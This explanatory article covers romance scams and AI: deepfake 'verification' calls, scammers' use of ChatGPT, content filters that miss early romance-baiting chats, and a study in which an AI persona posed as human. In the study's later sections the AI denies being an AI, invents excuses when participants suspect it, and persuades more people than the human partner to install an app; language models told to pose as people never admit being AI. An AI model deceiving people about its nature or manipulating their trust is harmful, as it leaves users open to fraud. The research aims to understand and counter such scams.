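One worker can keep dozens of typed conversations going by pasting in scripted replies, but can hold only one phone call at a time. A scammer who types doesn't need a voice that matches the persona's photographs. Colleagues can also take over a chat without the victim hearing a different voice, and 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

Whitty accepts that phone calls might in theory increase trust, but points out that victims can revisit written messages. Victims told Whitty that they continually reread romantic emails, which strengthened their feelings. Rereading can help people notice manipulation, but these victims reread the emails for enjoyment rather than to check them, much as the hyperpersonal model would predict.

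Text also normally gives people time to think before they answer, but a scammer can take that time away by setting a deadline. One woman had an hour and a half to send £2,500 for "diplomatic seals" on a parcel. She ran to the bank for an overdraft and recalled there was "no time to think".

AI makes typed scams harder to recognise by removing the bad spelling and clumsy phrasing that often give them away. From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. None described an AI running a whole scam by itself, partly because forced labour was still cheaper.

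Few victims seem to know about this. Only 626 of the romance complaints to the FBI in 2025, or 2.7%, mentioned AI, compared with 6% of investment fraud complaints. Victims could report AI only if they suspected it. The insiders' accounts make it plausible that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. The FBI treats the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as proof of this, but it isn't proof, because some of the scams may not have used AI.

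Even a careful reader might find nothing wrong with the early messages in a romance scam. Gressel and colleagues tested three automatic content filters on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, which covered the period before any request for money. No filter correctly flagged any of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of conversations from tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but only 2% of the romance conversations, and always for something harmless. These filters look for harmful content in individual messages, so they miss scammers who are still sending ordinary ones, such as questions about someone's day.

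### Video calls as proof

Scammers used voice long before they had AI. Some victims in Whitty's research spoke to their supposed partner by phone every day, and others took calls from a "doctor" or "diplomat" who backed up the story. One man thought the voice on the phone suited the photograph of a young white woman. The officer on the case confirmed that the scammer was a Ghanaian man. In his case at least, hearing a live voice did not expose the lie and may have made it more convincing.

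Video was harder to fake. In Whitty's research, scammers sometimes had victims turn on a webcam but never appeared on camera themselves. Their excuses for staying off camera gave victims a reason to doubt them, though many victims accepted the excuses.

Face-swapping software has removed that warning sign. Gressel and colleagues classed synthetic faces and voices as routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 insiders reported using them, and gave brief "verification" video calls with a swapped face as a typical use. The 75% applies to synthetic media as a whole, so fewer insiders may have described such calls. Some operations instead put a real person on camera for a short time, in which case looking for flaws in the image would not help the victim.

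A short video call can make months of text messages more believable because the victim sees the face in the photographs move and speak. The victim then goes back to typing, no longer doubting that the person exists but with no new evidence about what the person wants.

A video call is also much weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner is fake, and that 90% of genuine partners could manage a convincing call. If only 5% of scammers could do the same, a convincing call should reduce the victim's suspicion to about 5%. If face-swapping lets 80% of scammers manage one, suspicion should fall only to 47%, and a victim who still treats the call as strong proof will be far too confident that the partner is genuine.

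A short call gives the software less time to fail. If a visible glitch had a 3% chance of occurring each minute, about 9% of three-minute calls would have at least one, compared with 84% of hour-long calls. Pasternak and colleagues' participants caught 89% of swapped faces, but they were watching recordings, and someone on a first call with a person they love would probably catch fewer.

The FBI describes a similar trick in online job interviews, where some applicants' lip movements did not fully match their speech, or a cough or sneeze could be heard but not seen. It attributes these mismatches to altered voices, possibly deepfakes. A romance scam victim might notice the same problem and blame the connection.

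Gressel and colleagues suggest that people test an online partner with tasks that humans do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests may stop working as models improve, and a human scammer would pass them anyway. Whitty advises people to insist on meeting within a month of first contact and to move on if the other person finds reasons not to. This works against both human and AI impostors, but it also rules out some genuine partners who live far away.

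### How doubts arose and went away

Many of the victims in Whitty's study worked hard to check the story, asking for boarding passes or for news from the country where their partner claimed to be. The scammers supplied forged documents. Friends or relatives also told most of the victims that they were being duped, but the victims dismissed the warnings.

| What raised a doubt | What quieted it | Source |
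| --- | --- | --- |
| An American general was flying from Iraq on a Nigerian airline, which reminded the victim of Nigerian email scams | A new story that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work | Whitty |
| A friend was sceptical | A huge box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear, which convinced the friend too | Whitty |
| The partner never arrived for a visit the victim had paid for | An accident on the way to the airport | Whitty |
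| The proposed investment looked risky | Praise for the victim's caution, an apology, and an offer to let the victim manage the scammer's account | Gressel and colleagues |

In these cases, the victim noticed something, and either the victim or the scammer found an explanation for it. Whitty attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Victims who wanted the relationship to be real could reduce the discomfort by explaining away whatever didn't fit. The scammer also repairs the story whenever a victim voices a doubt, as interpersonal deception theory would predict.

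Some people got out in time. One man began asking questions when the story became "a little bit too much", and the scammer responded with anger and emotional blackmail, which drove him away. Another left after two weeks, when a supposed partner on a business trip to Nigeria asked for money. But during the interview, Whitty realised that a second scammer, who claimed to live in Romania, was still deceiving him. That scammer had waited more than a year before asking for money.

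The same man recognised one scam and missed another. He may have known the Nigerian story as a type of fraud, in which case his persuasion knowledge was too specific to help with a different story and a slower approach. Whitty attributes the difference more to the second scammer's skill at grooming.

In Junger and colleagues' Dutch survey, 77.9% of 393 victims of all kinds of fraud said they had noticed nothing that might have indicated a scam, which suggests that many victims have no doubts to explain away. Among those who avoided a fraud, 27.9% had spotted a factual mistake, such as a message about a child they didn't have, and 26.1% described a general feeling of distrust. A romance scammer who has spent months learning about someone's life will make fewer factual mistakes, but the survey can't confirm this because only 12 of the people who described how they avoided a fraud had been targeted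 by dating fraud.

Learning the truth did not always end the scam. Most of Whitty's victims who were told about the fraud by the authorities went back to the same scammer or fell for a new one. Some scammers admitted the fraud but said they had since fallen in love for real. Some victims described the relationship as an addiction and found it hard to leave even when they knew it was false.

### The people missing from these accounts

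Interviews with victims leave out people who still believe in the relationship and people who lost interest in a fake profile after three messages and never learned that it was fake. In the Dutch survey, 61 people reported an attempted dating fraud in 2020, and 20 of them, about a third, had lost money. Of the 558 people who reported phishing, only 35, about 6%, had fallen for it. Dating fraud may be unusually hard to resist, but phishing attempts are also much easier to recognise, so the failed ones are more likely to be counted.

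Scammers make the problem worse by choosing whom to pursue. According to Gressel and colleagues, they drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. The victims are therefore more trusting than the people scammers first contact, so their accounts will make people in general look worse at noticing manipulation than they are.

Such accounts also can't show whether video deceives people more effectively than text. Suppose scammers approach 10,000 people by text alone and 1% lose money, while another 500 get both texts and a video call and 10% lose money. Interviewers would find 100 victims of text and 50 of video, and might conclude that text was the greater danger, although the rate of loss was ten times as high with video. But the higher rate wouldn't show that the calls caused the extra losses, because scammers would mostly offer calls to people who were already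 interested.

Official figures have similar gaps. The FTC says most scams go unreported to the government. It estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, a review by Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues of romance fraud research from 2000 to 2021, found that all the data in studies of victims came from the richer countries of the Global North, except for some from Malaysia.

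### A week with two partners

An experiment can follow people whether or not they become suspicious. Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. They had each volunteer spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the volunteers did not know that an AI was involved. The conversations were friendly, not romantic, and the rules allowed only text.

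The AI wrote short, informal messages at a human pace, kept track of earlier conversations and sometimes got in touch first. It also denied being an AI if anyone asked.

Thirty-two people started and 22 finished. In questionnaires at the end, they reported more overall trust in the AI partner than in the human one (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) to install it, and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

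With so few people, the difference in compliance could be due to chance. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the significance test depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If no one installed both, ten complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and p = 0.18.

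The AI and the human partners also made different requests. The AI recommended a productivity app it had mentioned two days earlier, while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have found a productivity app more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers practise for months, so Gressel and colleagues regard the human results as a conservative estimate of what a real scam operation could achieve. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so some of the extra trust may have come from talking to it more.

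The volunteers came mainly from one university community, and a request to install an app is much less serious than a request for savings. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave people a good reason to trust them. The experiment shows that an AI can win trust by text over a week, but it doesn't show how many people would send the AI money.

### Dismissed doubts and correct guesses

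Some participants briefly suspected that their AI partner wasn't human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One participant found its answers suspiciously kind and asked whether it was using AI to write them. It replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and participants accepted that explanation.

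Asking a partner whether they are an AI is a poor way to find out. Gressel and colleagues instructed three language models to pose as a person and put five versions of the question "Are you an AI?" to each model, 20 times per version. In 300 attempts, no model admitted to being an AI. The participants' doubts faded after such denials, as truth-default theory would predict.

After the week, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly. People guessing would do that well about once in 16,500 experiments.

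Gressel and colleagues think hindsight bias is the most plausible explanation. Once participants knew that an AI had been present, they reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or excused. Similarly, scam victims often say they recognised the warning signs only after they learned of the fraud.

Hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was, may explain why the signs later seemed obvious. But it can't by itself explain why participants picked the right partner, because they didn't yet know which one was the AI. Something in their conversations, or in what the researchers told them, must have pointed to the answer. They may have been able to tell the two partners apart all along but had no reason to try until someone told them that one was an AI.

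The question was also easier than the one they had faced during the week. Choosing between two partners lets a person compare them, and one of the two has to be the AI. Signal detection theory adjusts for this by multiplying by the square root of two:

z(share correct) × √2 = d'

A score of 91% correct corresponds to a d' of about 1.9. The table below shows how often people with that ability would identify an AI if they had to judge each partner separately, at different levels of reluctance to suspect anyone (c). A c of 1 is about the level found in Groh and colleagues' experiment among people who watched political videos without a warning about fakes.

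| Task | AI partners identified | Human partners wrongly suspected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing which of two is the AI | 91% | 9% |
| Judging one partner, no bias (c = 0) | 83% | 17% |
| Judging one partner, reluctant (c = 1) | 48% | 3% |
| Judging one partner, very reluctant (c = 2) | 15% | 0.2% |

Ability is the same in every row, but the share of AI partners identified falls from 91% to 15%. The easier format explains only a small part of that drop, and reluctance explains the rest. So participants could have been good at telling AI partners from human ones and still have said almost nothing during the week. The calculation is rough because, with 22 people, the true share of correct choices could be as low as about 71%, which would mean a d' of only 0.8.

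The researchers may also have given participants a hint. Their message said that the AI was "designed to build trust", and participants had just filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. Someone who had noticed nothing mechanical about either partner could have chosen correctly by naming the one they trusted more. If some participants did this, the 20 correct answers would overstate how well people could recognise a machine from its messages.

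The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some participants halfway through the week whether either partner might be an AI, without saying that one was. Correct answers would show that people could already tell the difference. If participants picked out the AI only after learning that there was one, that knowledge would seem to have changed how they interpreted their conversations.

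Even a correct answer would have shown only that a participant had recognized a machine. Gressel and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone had noticed that both partners, human and AI, were working toward a request. Participants who had doubts couldn't ask to see or hear their partner because the rules banned calls. A real target could ask, but a brief face-swapped call might dispel doubts as easily as the AI's typed excuses did.
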